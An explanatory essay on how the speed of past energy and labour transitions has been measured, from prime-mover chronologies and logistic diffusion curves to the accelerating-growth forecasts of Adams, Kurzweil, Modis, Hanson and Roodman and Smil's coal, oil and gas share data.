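# Past Energy and Labour Transitions as a Guide to the Speed of Technological Change

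## What counts as a transition and how its speed is measured

An energy transition is a change in the sources that supply most of the energy, or in the machines and muscles that do most of the work, in a sector, a country or the world. Over about 10,000 years people have added draught animals, water wheels, windmills, steam engines, combustion engines and nuclear reactors to their own strength, and most of these took over some work that people or animals had done. Forecasters ask whether the shift from muscle to machines shows how fast the next large change will come. Some think it does, because new sources seem to have arrived at shorter and shorter intervals, and artificial intelligence (AI) would continue the series. Others point out that steam and electricity took decades to spread, and they expect AI to spread slowly too.

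Part of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Smil (2004), in *World History and Energy*, divided human history by its main energy sources and found "the shrinking duration of successive energy eras". People relied on muscle alone for hundreds of thousands of years, then on draught animals for several millennia before water wheels and windmills mattered, and engines burning fossil fuels became widespread only in the last few centuries. Yet Penn State's *Energy Transitions*, a course page that draws on Smil's later books, describes the rise of each new fuel as slow, taking decades or more. Both can be true, because new sources can start more often while each one spreads no faster than the last.

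### Fuels, machines and services

Energy goes through several steps before people use it. O'Connor (2010), in *Energy Transitions*, separates resources (coal, wind), carriers (electricity, petrol), converters (engines, lamps) and the services that people want, such as light or motion. Primary energy is energy as people take it from nature, in forms such as wood, coal, oil and uranium. A prime mover is anything that turns energy into mechanical work, whether a person, an ox, a water wheel or a turbine. Fenichel, in *Growth and Diffusion of Power in Manufacturing, 1838—1919*, used a narrower definition, which required a prime mover to convert the energy of nature directly into motion. He therefore did not count electric motors as prime movers for the economy as a whole. A motor runs on current that a turbine or an engine has already produced, so adding the two together would count the same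 work twice.

Fuels and machines can change separately. O'Connor imagines two American homes between 1850 and 1900. The one in Philadelphia goes from a coal-oil lamp to a coal-gas light to an electric bulb powered by coal, using three converters but one resource. The one on the frontier keeps the same basic lamp and fills it with lard oil, then coal oil, then kerosene. The Philadelphia home ends up with much better light, but a chart of fuels would show a change only on the frontier. Similarly, England already relied heavily on coal by 1700, so the arrival of the steam engine barely shows in coal's share of English energy.

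Definitions of a transition differ. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, reserve the word for a change in the state of a whole energy system, such as the move from wood, wind, water and muscle to coal and steam. Swapping one kind of cooking stove for another would count only as a substitution. Smil's 2010 definition, which Penn State quotes, is the time from the introduction of a new primary energy source until it has a substantial share of the market. The analyst decides what share is substantial, and that choice can change the measured length of a transition by decades.

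### A chronology of prime movers

Most of the dates and powers in the table are Smil's. The power of a person and the decade of the combustion engine come from Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world*. The power of an early steam engine comes from a University of Houston list, and the rating of Karl Benz's first car engine is from Nakicenovic (1986), *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*. The reactor's power is a round number for a large modern plant.

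| Prime mover | First use | Typical power (watts) | What the date marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Prehistory | 75, sustained | The baseline |
| Draught animal | Within the last 10,000 years | 300 (ox) to 700 (good 18th-century horse) | A gradual process with no single date |
| Water wheel | 1st century BCE | Under 4,000 (average around 1700) | Earliest surviving mention |
| Windmill | 947 CE | Under 5,000 (18th-century average) | An early written record, from Iran |
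| Newcomen steam engine | 1712 | About 9,000 | First practical engine |
| Internal combustion engine | 1860s | About 1,100 (Benz, 1880s) | Start of development, to the decade |
| Steam turbine | 1884 | 10,000,000 (largest in 1900) | Charles Parsons's patent |
| Nuclear reactor | Mid-1950s | About 1,000,000,000 | First use for generating electricity |

Several of these dates are conventions, and other choices would be reasonable. Smil (2017), in *Preindustrial Prime Movers and Fuels*, reports that the earliest literary reference to a water mill is a poem of the first century BCE, but that one historian places the invention some two centuries earlier, probably in Alexandria. The windmill's date of 947 comes from a description of what is now eastern Iran; clear European records begin only in the late twelfth century. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 did little except pump water out of mines,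 so 1769, when James Watt patented the improvements that made steam useful elsewhere, may be a better date for general-purpose power. If the combustion engine dates from Benz's car rather than from the 1860s, it arrives in the same decade as the steam turbine, with almost no gap between them.

The reactor fits least well on the list because it only heats water, and the steam drives a turbine of a type that engineers had been building since the 1880s. Fission is a new primary energy source from the mid-1950s, but a strict list of prime movers might leave out the reactor, while it would include the water turbine (1832) and the gas turbine (1930s). Every such addition or omission changes the intervals, which matters a good deal when extrapolating from them.

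The power figures are also less certain than they look. The University of Houston puts the output of a labourer working all day at 0.05 horsepower, or about 37 watts, which is half the figure in the table. Smil notes that before 1800, estimates of how many men equalled one horse ranged from two to fourteen. Errors of this size hardly matter against the whole range, since the peak power of a single prime mover rose about 15 million times in 10,000 years. More than 99% of that rise, according to Smil, took place in the twentieth century. This is correct in watts but exaggerates how abruptly growth sped up, because nearly all of any long exponential rise comes at its end in absolute units. In multiples, peak power grew about 100,000-fold up to 1900 and about 150-fold afterwards, though the later growth was still far faster per year.

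The date of a technology's first use is also a poor guide to how widely it was used. In 1850, well over a century after Newcomen's engine, water wheels in the United States still did more than twice as much useful work as coal-fired steam engines. In parts of Europe, people used draught animals, water wheels, windmills and steam engines side by side for more than 150 years.

### Three measures of speed

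Three quantities get called the speed of technological change:

- **Interval between sources:** the years from the first practical use of one new source or prime mover to that of the next.
- **Formative phase:** the years from a technology's first commercial use until about 2.5% of its potential users have it.
- **Turnover time**, written Δt: the years a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final share.

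Suppose four new sources come into use in years 0, 100, 150 and 175, each with a turnover time of 60 years. The turnover time is constant, but the intervals between arrivals halve from 100 years to 50 and then to 25, so someone looking only at the arrival dates would see dramatic acceleration. The intervals shrink because the later sources start spreading before the previous ones have finished.

There is no general reason for the two numbers to change together. The interval depends on how often someone gets a new device to work, and more inventors can shorten it. Turnover depends on how quickly users scrap old equipment and how quickly firms and governments can build mines, roads and grids. Grubler and colleagues mention one case of steady turnover, in which the American road fleet switched from horses to cars about as quickly as it adopted pollution controls roughly sixty years later.

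Overlap between transitions could reduce the final share of the market that each source reaches. In Nakicenovic's model of several technologies competing for one market, each technology grows, levels off and declines, and its growth usually ends before it has taken the whole market. If new sources start at shorter intervals but still grow slowly, a later one may well catch up with an earlier one that is still growing.

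The formative phase is harder to date than the other two. Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, measure it from when a technology first goes on sale as a continuing series of products, rather than a one-off, until it reaches 2.5% of potential adopters. The phase averaged 22 years across 16 energy technologies, ranging from 4 years for an oil refining process to 85 for stationary steam engines. But when they used the earliest defensible start and the latest defensible end, the average rose to 75 years. Wind power, for example, was first used in the 1890s, but series production in Denmark began almost a century later, so its formative phase lasted either 15 or 115 years, depending on the dates chosen.

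Bento and Wilson found no clear trend towards shorter formative phases among newer technologies, but with 16 cases and such wide error bars, they could easily have missed a modest one. The sample also contains only technologies that reached a mass market, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a technology never leaves its formative phase.

### The logistic curve

Turnover time has an exact meaning because researchers usually fit the same curve to a technology's rising share. The logistic curve is a symmetrical S:

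s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here s is the share at time t as a fraction of the final share, t₀ is the year in which the technology is halfway there, and k sets the steepness. Rearranging gives

ln(s / (1 − s)) = k(t − t₀)

so that the quantity on the left rises along a straight line. At 90% it equals ln 9, and at 10% it equals −ln 9. The distance between them is 2 ln 9, or ln 81, and the line covers that distance at a rate of k per year. Hence

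Δt = ln 81 / k ≈ 4.39 / k

Going from 1% to 50% takes ln 99 / k, or about 4.60 / k. With k = 0.1 per year, a technology needs 43.9 years to go from 10% to 90% and 46.0 years to go from 1% to 50%. The two periods are close enough that Grubler and colleagues treat them as equal. This is convenient because some historians report one and some the other. The flat start of the curve, from 1% to 10%, takes 24 years, more than half the time needed to go from 1% to 50%.

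The choice of thresholds can make a transition look quick. Benjamin Sovacool, an energy scholar who collected cases of fast transitions, measured them up to 25% of the market, while much of the historical literature measures up to 50%. In a reply, Grubler and colleagues say that this halved the times. Their complaint is fair, but the correction is smaller than they suggest. On a logistic curve, stopping at 25% instead of 50% halves the time only if the count begins at 10%. If it begins at 1%, the time falls by about a quarter.

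A more serious limitation is that calculating Δt requires a technology's final share, which nobody knows while the technology is young. Researchers can measure its growth rate at that stage, but they can only guess its turnover time. For example, if k is again 0.1, a technology that now holds 2% of a market is increasing its share by 9.8% a year if it will eventually take the whole market, and by 9% a year if it will level off at a fifth. Ordinary noise in the data would hide that difference. Bento and Wilson left mobile phones off their chart of diffusion curves because the level at which ownership would stop rising was still uncertain.

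### Stocks, flows and shares

A share also has to be defined as a share of either the stock or the flow. The stock is everything in use, such as all the cars on the road. The flow is what people add in a given year, such as the cars they buy. Stocks generally take longer to change than flows, which can change almost at once.

The standard example is the catalytic converter, a device that cleans a car's exhaust. American emission rules effectively required it on new cars from 1975. According to Grubler and colleagues, every new car had one within a year, but converters took ten years to reach 80% of the cars on the road and twenty to reach 98%. Drivers could no longer buy a new car without one, so the delay came from the time it took old cars to wear out. Reaching 80% in ten years means replacing or adding about 8% of the fleet each year, which is roughly the normal rate for a car market.

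The figures of 80% and 98% match the change that a logistic curve with a turnover time of ten years gives after ten and twenty years, so they come partly from the fitted curve and partly from counts of cars. Nakicenovic, the original source of the case, reported in 1986 that half the fleet had converters by 1980, but only projected near-complete coverage by 1990.

Brazil's flex-fuel cars, which can run on petrol or ethanol, show a further gap between owning a machine and using a particular fuel. They made up about 90% of new car purchases in 2009, but only 40% of registered cars in 2010, when the Brazilian ethanol they burned supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport. A writer could use any of these three figures to describe the progress of the same transition.

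Shares can also mislead when the total is growing. Hydropower supplied 32% of American electricity in 1949. Over the next 25 years, a period of rapid dam building, its output tripled, but total generation rose about sixfold, so its share fell to 16%. O'Connor explains that dams were still cheap where good sites existed, but fossil-fuelled plants could expand faster. More recently, The Conversation puts fossil fuels' share of world energy at 87% in 2000 and 82% in 2022. Fossil fuel use still rose over that period, because total energy demand grew by far more than the roughly 6% needed to offset the fall in share.

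### Replacing a fuel and replacing a worker

None of these measures shows directly how much human work a new technology replaced. English households that switched from wood to coal changed fuels but saved little or no labour. Draught animals saved labour without any new industrial fuel. Visualizing Energy estimates that a strong adult needs about 400 hours to till a hectare by hand and about 65 with a pair of oxen, a sixfold saving. The water mill saved more. Smil calculates that fewer than ten people running a small mill could grind enough flour in a day for a town of 3,500, while hand milling would have taken at least 250 labourers.

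The distinction matters for AI because the forecasts are mainly about machines doing human work, not about where the power comes from. A new energy source can increase the demand for labour while it spreads. Early coal mining needed more people, including boys as young as six, and draught horses often hauled the coal out of the pits. Smil finds the same effect in ironmaking and manufacturing early in industrialisation. Coal's share of energy in those decades does not measure how quickly machines displaced workers, because coal use and the demand for heavy human labour were rising together.

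## Lists of milestones and long-run growth series

People have been extrapolating the history of power into the future for more than a century. In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) measured progress by coal because most people in the nineteenth century already did. He estimated that the power the world got from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and he thought the power of ocean steamers had grown at roughly the same rate. In 1905 anyone could buy passage on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gave him 234 horsepower for 1835.

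He named no ship of 1835 to compare with that number. The *Great Western*, which began crossing the Atlantic in 1838, had about 750 horsepower, while his rule gives 289 for that year, so the power of steamers actually doubled every twelve or thirteen years. His rate was still reasonable for a historian's rough calculation. He then projected the rate forward and concluded that every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power".

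### Adams's doubling and his phases

The coal figures support Adams up to 1900, but only because he counted power rather than tonnes. World coal use rose from 28 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 1840 to 480 million in 1900, according to Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World Energy Consumption 1800-2000*. That is a 17-fold rise, or one doubling every 14.6 years. The true rate may be a little slower, since the early figures probably miss some English coal exports. Adams estimated that the power obtained from each ton grew three- or fourfold over the same sixty years. Multiplying the two gives a rise of between 51 and 69 times, a range that includes the 64-fold rise produced by doubling every decade.

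Adams was writing near the end of the trend. Coal use grew by about half between 1900 and 1910, fell slightly by 1920, and doubled only a little over twice in the whole century. Coal alone is an unfair test, because oil, gas and electricity took over much of its work and Adams expected new forces to appear. With those included, the use of modern energy rose 16-fold between 1900 and 2000, which is four doublings instead of ten. Better engines cannot make up the difference. Ten doublings is a factor of 1,024, so a unit of fuel would have had to yield 64 times as much work in 2000 as in 1900. A good steam engine of 1900 already turned more than a tenth of its fuel's energy into work, so efficiency could improve tenfold at most.

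Adams's 1909 essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, divides history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. He dated the Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900. Squaring its 300 years gave 90,000 for the preceding Religious Phase. Taking square roots gave about 17 and a half years for an Electric Phase, ending in 1917, and about four for an Ethereal Phase, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". He added that the end would come in about 2025 if the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer.

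Some modern accounts blur these dates. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, treat Adams as a forerunner of the technological singularity, the idea that progress will become almost infinitely fast. They report that he expected this by 2025, but his main date was 1921 and 2025 was the fallback.

Another flaw in the rule, which no choice of dates can fix, is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the Electric Phase would have lasted five years. Calculated in decades, it would have lasted 55 years. The series also never ends, because repeated square roots approach one, and the phases would settle at about a year each. Historians disagree about how seriously Adams meant his borrowings from physics. Burich notes in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*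 that most think he was in earnest, but a few think he was pushing scientific determinism to a deliberately absurd conclusion.

### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

The obvious objection to extrapolations like Adams's is that growth runs into limits. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts this for single technologies but not for technology as a whole. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that any one method follows an S-curve, improving exponentially until it nears its limits, when a different method takes over and continues the improvement. He also argues that these "paradigm shifts" come faster and faster, because each generation of tools helps people make the next. He estimated that they were happening at twice the rate of a decade earlier.

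Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century, which used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. This is a proper measurement in a unit that others can check, and it shows that successive S-curves can sustain exponential growth for a century.

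Technology in general has no such unit. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, and one unit of progress is what the world achieved in a year at the pace of 2000, then the twenty-first century will contain

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2)(2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 units

and the twentieth contained about 14. Kurzweil's own figures were 20,000 and 25, presumably because he also had the doubling time shrinking. The arithmetic is fine as far as it goes, but the doubling itself is a judgement about which changes count as paradigm shifts.

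Chains that stopped are also easy to find, because a limit on one method gives people a reason to look for another but does not guarantee that they will find one. The liner *United States*, which entered service in 1952, had about 240,000 horsepower, only three doublings more than Adams's steamer 47 years earlier. Passengers then moved to jet aircraft, which crossed the Atlantic more than ten times as fast. That switch is what Kurzweil describes, but airliners today fly at about the same speed as those of the late 1950s, and the one faster successor, Concorde, left service in 2003.

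### Modis and the larger S-curve

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, also accepts the chain of S-curves, but he thinks that the chain as a whole follows a larger S-curve. The early part of any logistic curve is almost exactly exponential. In the notation of the previous section, where s is the share of the final level so far reached, the matching exponential lies above the S-curve by a fraction

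s / (1 − s)

The gap between the curves is about 5% when growth has reached a twentieth of its ceiling, and 100% at the halfway point. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) suggests that people can tell the curves apart once the gap reaches 15%, when s, the fraction of the ceiling reached, is 0.13 and the ceiling is roughly seven times the current level. That threshold seems reasonable for good annual data, but the gap would have to be much bigger for milestones whose dates may be off by a third.

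The dispute is unusually direct because Kurzweil's 2005 book used a set of milestones that Modis had collected. Modis took 302 events from fifteen timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters, running from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If I is that constant importance and Δtᵢ the wait after milestone i, the change is

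ΔCᵢ = I / Δtᵢ

so halving the wait doubles the change. He then fitted the changes in two ways, once with an exponential and once with the bell-shaped curve that gives the speed of growth along an S-curve. The S-curve fitted slightly better. The forecasts were very different:

| Milestone after the internet | Exponential fit | S-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
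| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

If the exponential trend had held, milestones would have been arriving every six days by 2022, and change would have become infinite less than a year later. This did not happen. Twenty years after his first forecast, Modis pointed out in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that milestones due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had failed to appear. Modis (2024) still forecast the next two for about 2033 and 2078.

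Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI as a milestone about as important as the internet and expects the next milestone in 2050–2052. If the AI milestone dates from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it came 13 years after the exponential forecast and 11 years before the S-curve forecast, so neither was accurate. Modis (2026) still holds that change may soon begin to slow. The exponential has clearly failed on these data, but that does not make the S-curve right, and Modis has used an S-curve before to predict, too early, that the spread of the internet would level off.

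Another problem is that shrinking intervals alone don't show whether the whole process is building towards its peak or petering out. In Modis's account, milestones of equal importance come closest together at the middle of the large S-curve, when change is fastest. Elsewhere in the same 2012 chapter, he says product life cycles are longest at the middle and shortest at the two ends. On this account, a loading-dock worker who notices computer models changing three times as often as before could infer that the technology is about 87% exhausted. The two claims are mathematically compatible because the products, unlike the milestones, bring steps of different sizes.

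### Six dates and where they lead

The same extrapolation works on prime movers, and the list is short enough to do by hand. Take draught animals at 4000 BC, the water wheel at 100 BC, the European windmill at 1180, Newcomen's steam engine at 1712, Nikolaus Otto's four-stroke engine at 1876 and the first reactor to supply a power grid at 1954 (several of these dates are conventions, as the previous section explained). The intervals are 3,900, 1,279, 532, 164 and 78 years. Each is between 31% and 48% of the one before, and the average factor, as a geometric mean, is

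r = (78 / 3,900)^(1/4) ≈ 0.38

If the shrinking continues, the next interval is 78r, the one after it 78r², and so on. Together they add up to

78r / (1 − r) ≈ 47 years

New sources should therefore have appeared in 1983, 1994 and 1998, with infinitely many more before the series reached its limit in about 2001.

The limit is a property of the arithmetic. Any series of intervals that shrinks by a constant factor has a finite sum, so it will always produce a date at which everything happens at once. The date also depends heavily on the list:

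| List | Average factor | Next source due | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six dates | 0.38 | 1983 | 2001 |
| Without the 1876 engine | 0.40 | 2050 | 2113 |
| With the gas turbine (1939) added | 0.33 | 1959 | 1961 |
| With the sail (about 3500 BC) added | 0.69 | 2008 | 2127 |

All four lists are defensible. Otto's engine burns fuel to drive a piston, so one could treat it as a refinement of steam power. The gas turbine is a prime mover by any ordinary definition and drives most airliners. Sails used wind to move ships thousands of years before the first windmill. Yet the limits these lists give span 166 years. The date of the windmill makes no difference, because the geometric mean uses only the first interval, the last interval and the number of steps between them. Moving the windmill back to its Iranian date of 947 leaves the limit at 2001.

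So far no successor to fission has arrived. By late 2026 the wait since 1954 has reached 72 years, nearly as long as the gap between Otto's engine and the reactor. Smil (2006), in *Energy at the Crossroads*, counted many new energy converters since the Second World War but no new prime movers, and no new source apart from fission on a globally significant scale. Counting the silicon solar cell, which has since become a large source of electricity, would make the last interval zero, because Bell Labs demonstrated it in 1954, the same year as the reactor. If the list leaves out Otto's engine, the pattern is not yet contradicted, because the next source is not due until 2050. But most of the world's cars use that engine, so it is hard to put much weight on a pattern that depends on omitting it.

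The shrinking is probably not pure chance, since five different intervals in random order would run from longest to shortest only once in 120 times. But six dates give just four ratios, which is very little data for estimating a trend. The shrinking could also have nothing to do with technology, because people remember recent events better than old ones and divide them more finely.

Modis concedes that fading memory alone could produce the whole exponential pattern in his data. When an acquaintance told him that he should have included Facebook, which she thought as important as the internet, he wondered whether anyone would agree in a thousand years. His sources add to the problem. He had supplied the dates for one timeline himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and part of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

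LePoire (2019), in *Exploration of Historical Transitions with Simple Analogies and Empirical Event Rates*, lists different transitions, about 15,000, 5,000, 1,500, 500, 150 and 50 years ago. Each phase is about a third as long as the last. A list spaced this way back from the present will converge on the present whenever it is written. LePoire's calendar dates, which run from 13,000 BCE to 1960, converge on about 2013, six years before he published them. Adams's limit fell twelve years after he wrote, and Modis's exponential, which takes 2000 as the present, reaches its limit in about 2022. Three cases are weak evidence, but all three limits fall close to the time of writing, as we would expect if the apparent acceleration came in large part from people remembering recent events better.

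This is less of a problem for lists of prime movers than for lists of everything since the Big Bang, because there have been few prime movers and they are fairly clearly defined. But the sail is easy to forget, and restoring it moves the limit by more than a century.

### Bursts of invention

Smil thinks technology advances through engineers' constant gradual improvements and through bursts of invention, rather than by steady acceleration. The bursts come at irregular, unpredictable intervals, and each sets the pattern for generations. The greatest ran from 1867 to 1914 and produced electricity supply, steam turbines, combustion engines, cheap steel and synthetic fertiliser. A smaller one in the 1930s and 1940s brought gas turbines, nuclear fission, computers and semiconductors.

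If milestones come in bursts, the intervals within a burst are short, so anyone who draws up a list during one or soon after will see acceleration. Adams was writing in the middle of the first burst. Long gaps between bursts would explain the wait since 1954, which is puzzling if intervals are expected to keep shrinking. Machines can also mature quickly within a burst and change little afterwards. Smil calculates that the petrol engine had made more than 80% of its 1885–2006 performance gains by 1910.

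LePoire cites some support from outside energy: Jonathan Huebner's analysis, which found that innovations per head of population peaked in the late nineteenth century. But Huebner's result also depends on a list of innovations, as do Smil's bursts. Smil applied no statistical test, and one would be hard to devise with only two bursts. His evidence is also much stronger for engines than for electronics. He says there is "no Moore's law for energy systems", meaning nothing like the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, so the lack of new prime movers since 1954 is weak evidence of how fast computing can advance.

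### Hanson's growth modes

Measuring total output avoids the need to choose milestones, but until recently nobody recorded it. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used estimates of world output going back two million years. He found that three modes of growth fitted them well, one each for foraging, farming and industry, and each with its own steady doubling time. He gave rounder figures in a 2008 article, *Economics of the Singularity*. The last column below shows what would happen if growth sped up again by as much as it did in either of the two earlier jumps.

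| Source | Foraging | Farming | Industry | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson (2000) | 224,000 years | 909 years | 6.3 years | 9 to 16 days |
| Hanson (2008) | 250,000 years | 900 years | 15 years | 20 days to 3 months |

An economy that doubles every fortnight is hard to imagine, but Hanson points out that modern growth would have been hard for a pre-industrial farmer to imagine too. In his data, each growth mode multiplied output by a few hundred before the next took over. On that basis, he thought a new mode might appear within about a century, most likely because of machine intelligence. He called this a weak suggestion, which seems right, because three modes give only two jumps and there is no particular reason to expect a third to be the same size, or to happen at all.

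The doubling time for industry is also less reliable than it looks. Doubling every 6.3 years means growing by nearly 12% a year, which the world economy has never sustained. The figure comes from a fitted curve in which industry gradually takes over from farming, so it does not require the economy to have reached that rate yet. In recent decades the economy has grown by closer to 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years.

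Hanson's scheme, like Smil's, has long steady periods separated by sudden breaks. Neither gives a date for the next break. A forecaster who wants a date needs a model in which growth speeds up continuously.

### Roodman's explosion date

The simplest model of that kind adds one term to ordinary exponential growth:

dY/dt = a·Y^(1+B)

Here Y is output, and a and B are constants. If B is zero, output grows at the fixed rate a. If B is positive, the growth rate is a·Y^B, which rises as the economy gets larger, and each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before. If B is 0.5, this factor is 0.71. If the next doubling then takes 20 years, all the later ones together take another 48, and output becomes infinite after 68 years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. The calculation is the same as for the six dates, with doublings of output in place of new prime movers.

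A respectable theory supports the equation. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that for most of history a larger population meant more inventors, whose ideas everyone could use. Better techniques then fed more people, who had more ideas. This loop makes the growth rate rise with population, as the equation requires.

Population has already provided one test of extrapolating hyperbolic growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. It stayed fairly accurate for a surprisingly long time, giving 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. For the start of 2025 it gives 96 billion, more than ten times the actual population. The predicted date has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive. The feedback loop behind the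 curve had broken decades earlier, when people in richer countries began having fewer children, and the growth rate of world population has been falling since the late 1960s.

Hyperbolic growth has continued to describe output better than population, because people became richer as their numbers grew more slowly. David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His model includes random shocks, so growth can stay above or below the trend for long periods, and it produces a range of possible futures instead of a single path. Output eventually became infinite in nearly all of these futures, with a median date of 2047.

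Roodman took the result as a sign that the growth process is unstable, not that output would become infinite. He showed that the model could also produce a collapse if production could use up natural resources. He also found that, compared with the model's forecasts, growth had been surprisingly fast in the early industrial period and surprisingly slow since the 1970s. The slow period matters more for judging a date in the 2040s because it is the most recent and by far the best measured part of the series.

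### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, challenged this approach in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the ancient figures are too poor to show that growth sped up smoothly, since many are little more than guesses. For most of the period, researchers estimate output by multiplying estimated population by an assumed income per person, usually close to subsistence.

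The US Census Bureau's compilation of historical estimates puts world population at between 5 and 20 million in 5000 BC, between 170 and 400 million in AD 1 and between 254 and 345 million in AD 1000. Average growth could therefore have been between 0.04% and 0.09% a year over the first five thousand years. Over the next thousand, the population could have grown by as much as 0.07% a year, or it could have shrunk. These ranges are too wide to show whether growth was speeding up before the Middle Ages, and a model that fits the estimates closely is partly fitting the assumptions behind them.

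Garfinkel's other main objection is that more than one model can fit the data. Nearly all of the clear acceleration occurred in the industrial era, and it can be explained by either a hyperbolic curve or slow growth with one large jump around the Industrial Revolution. If growth is hyperbolic, further acceleration is to be expected. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off with its own causes, the past gives no particular reason to expect another jump this century. Garfinkel also noted that growth has not accelerated for about half a century, as one would expect if Kremer's loop depended on rising birth rates and birth rates have stopped rising.

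Defenders of the hyperbolic view have some good replies. Estimates of ancient growth rates could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the rise from less than 0.1% a year to 3% is much larger than that, so growth did speed up a great deal over the long run. Anyone who treats the present rate as permanent has to explain why no earlier rate lasted. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay that noisy acceleration would produce occasional bursts like the Industrial Revolution, and that the timing of that burst would not be especially surprising.

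That last reply makes the model hard to test, because noise large enough to account for the Industrial Revolution could also account for fifty years of steady growth. Hardly anything that happens in a single lifetime could then count against the model. Noise on that scale could also delay the explosion by generations, which makes the predicted date much less useful. The replies therefore defend the possibility of faster growth better than they defend the 2047 date. The theory behind the model also requires something to restore the link between more output and more inventors, now that population no longer does so. Whether machines could do this depends on how growth models treat automation, not on the ancient population figures.

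## Energy statistics: how long each change of source took

Records of coal, oil and gas are much more reliable than estimates of ancient output, because merchants sold these fuels by weight or volume and governments taxed many of the sales. In *Energy and Civilization*, Smil (2017) traces world coal output from 10 million tonnes in 1810 to a billion in 1910 and more than 8 billion in 2015. British series go back centuries further. Pearson, an economist who compiled many of them with Roger Fouquet, used market-town records, tax data and the accounts of the Navy, hospitals, schools and Oxford and Cambridge colleges. Most of the early records come from southern England, and Pearson cautions that they show only broad trends.

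The use of wood and fodder is harder to measure. Nobody weighed the sticks that villagers gathered or the hay that their oxen ate, so historians usually multiply the number of people or animals by an assumed consumption per head. These estimates strongly affect the figures for the nineteenth century. In Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades*, Vaclav Smil calculates that over that century, which most people think of as the age of coal, wood, charcoal and crop residues supplied 85% of the world's energy.

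Errors in the wood estimates turn out to affect dates more than durations. While coal and biomass (wood, charcoal and straw) were almost the only fuels, coal's share s was tied to the two quantities by

s / (1 − s) = coal / biomass

and the logarithm of this ratio is what rises in a straight line on a logistic curve. Suppose people really burned 25% more biomass than the estimates, in every year. The line then drops by ln 1.25 without changing its slope, so coal reaches each share about four and a half years later, but the time between any two shares stays the same. An error that shrank as records improved would change the duration too. If the estimates were that far out in 1840 but correct by 1900, coal's rise from 5% to 50% took about 55 years instead of the 60 that Smil gives.

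The results also depend on what is counted as energy. Smil's shares cover fuels, while *Power to the People* (Kander 2014) also counts food, wind and water. Adding the food eaten by people and draught animals to the total lowers coal's share in every year, so coal passes each threshold later.

### Coal, oil and gas

Smil starts counting when a fuel supplies 5% of the world total. The table lists his transition times alongside each fuel's growth in quantity over roughly a century, with annual rates calculated from his output figures.

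| Fuel | Reached 5% | Years from 5% to 25% | Growth in quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | About 1840 | 35 | 100-fold, 1810–1910 (4.7% a year) |
| Oil | 1915 | 40 | 300-fold, late 1880s–1988 (5.9% a year) |
| Natural gas | About 1930 | 55 | 1,000-fold, late 1880s–1991 (6.9% a year) |

Each new fuel took longer than the one before to gain market share, even though each grew faster in quantity. Both were possible because total demand was also growing faster in the twentieth century, so a fuel had to grow faster to gain share. Gas has some advantage in the last column because its count starts from almost nothing, but oil does not. Ten million tonnes of oil hold more energy than ten million tonnes of coal, so oil started from at least a comparable base and still grew faster.

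Whether gas spread more slowly than coal depends on where its share levels off. Coal peaked at about 55% of world fuel in the 1910s. It took 60 years to rise from 5% to 50%, or from roughly a tenth to nine-tenths of that peak, so 60 years is nearly its turnover time. If gas eventually took the whole market, its first 55 years would imply a turnover time of about 130 years. If it levels off at 27%, they imply about 60 years, the same as coal. So gas has spread either more slowly than coal or at the same speed towards a share half as large, and neither would be an acceleration.

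Smil attributed the similar pace to the cost of equipment. A new fuel needs its own mines or wells, transport, and engines or furnaces, and owners of the old equipment have a strong incentive to keep using it until it wears out. He valued the world's fossil-fuel infrastructure at $20 trillion or more, and noted that China had added almost 300 gigawatts of coal-fired power stations between 2001 and 2010 and expected to run them for at least thirty years. He concluded that a new source needs 50 to 75 years to gain a large share of the world market, but conceded that three past transitions cannot determine the pace of the next one.

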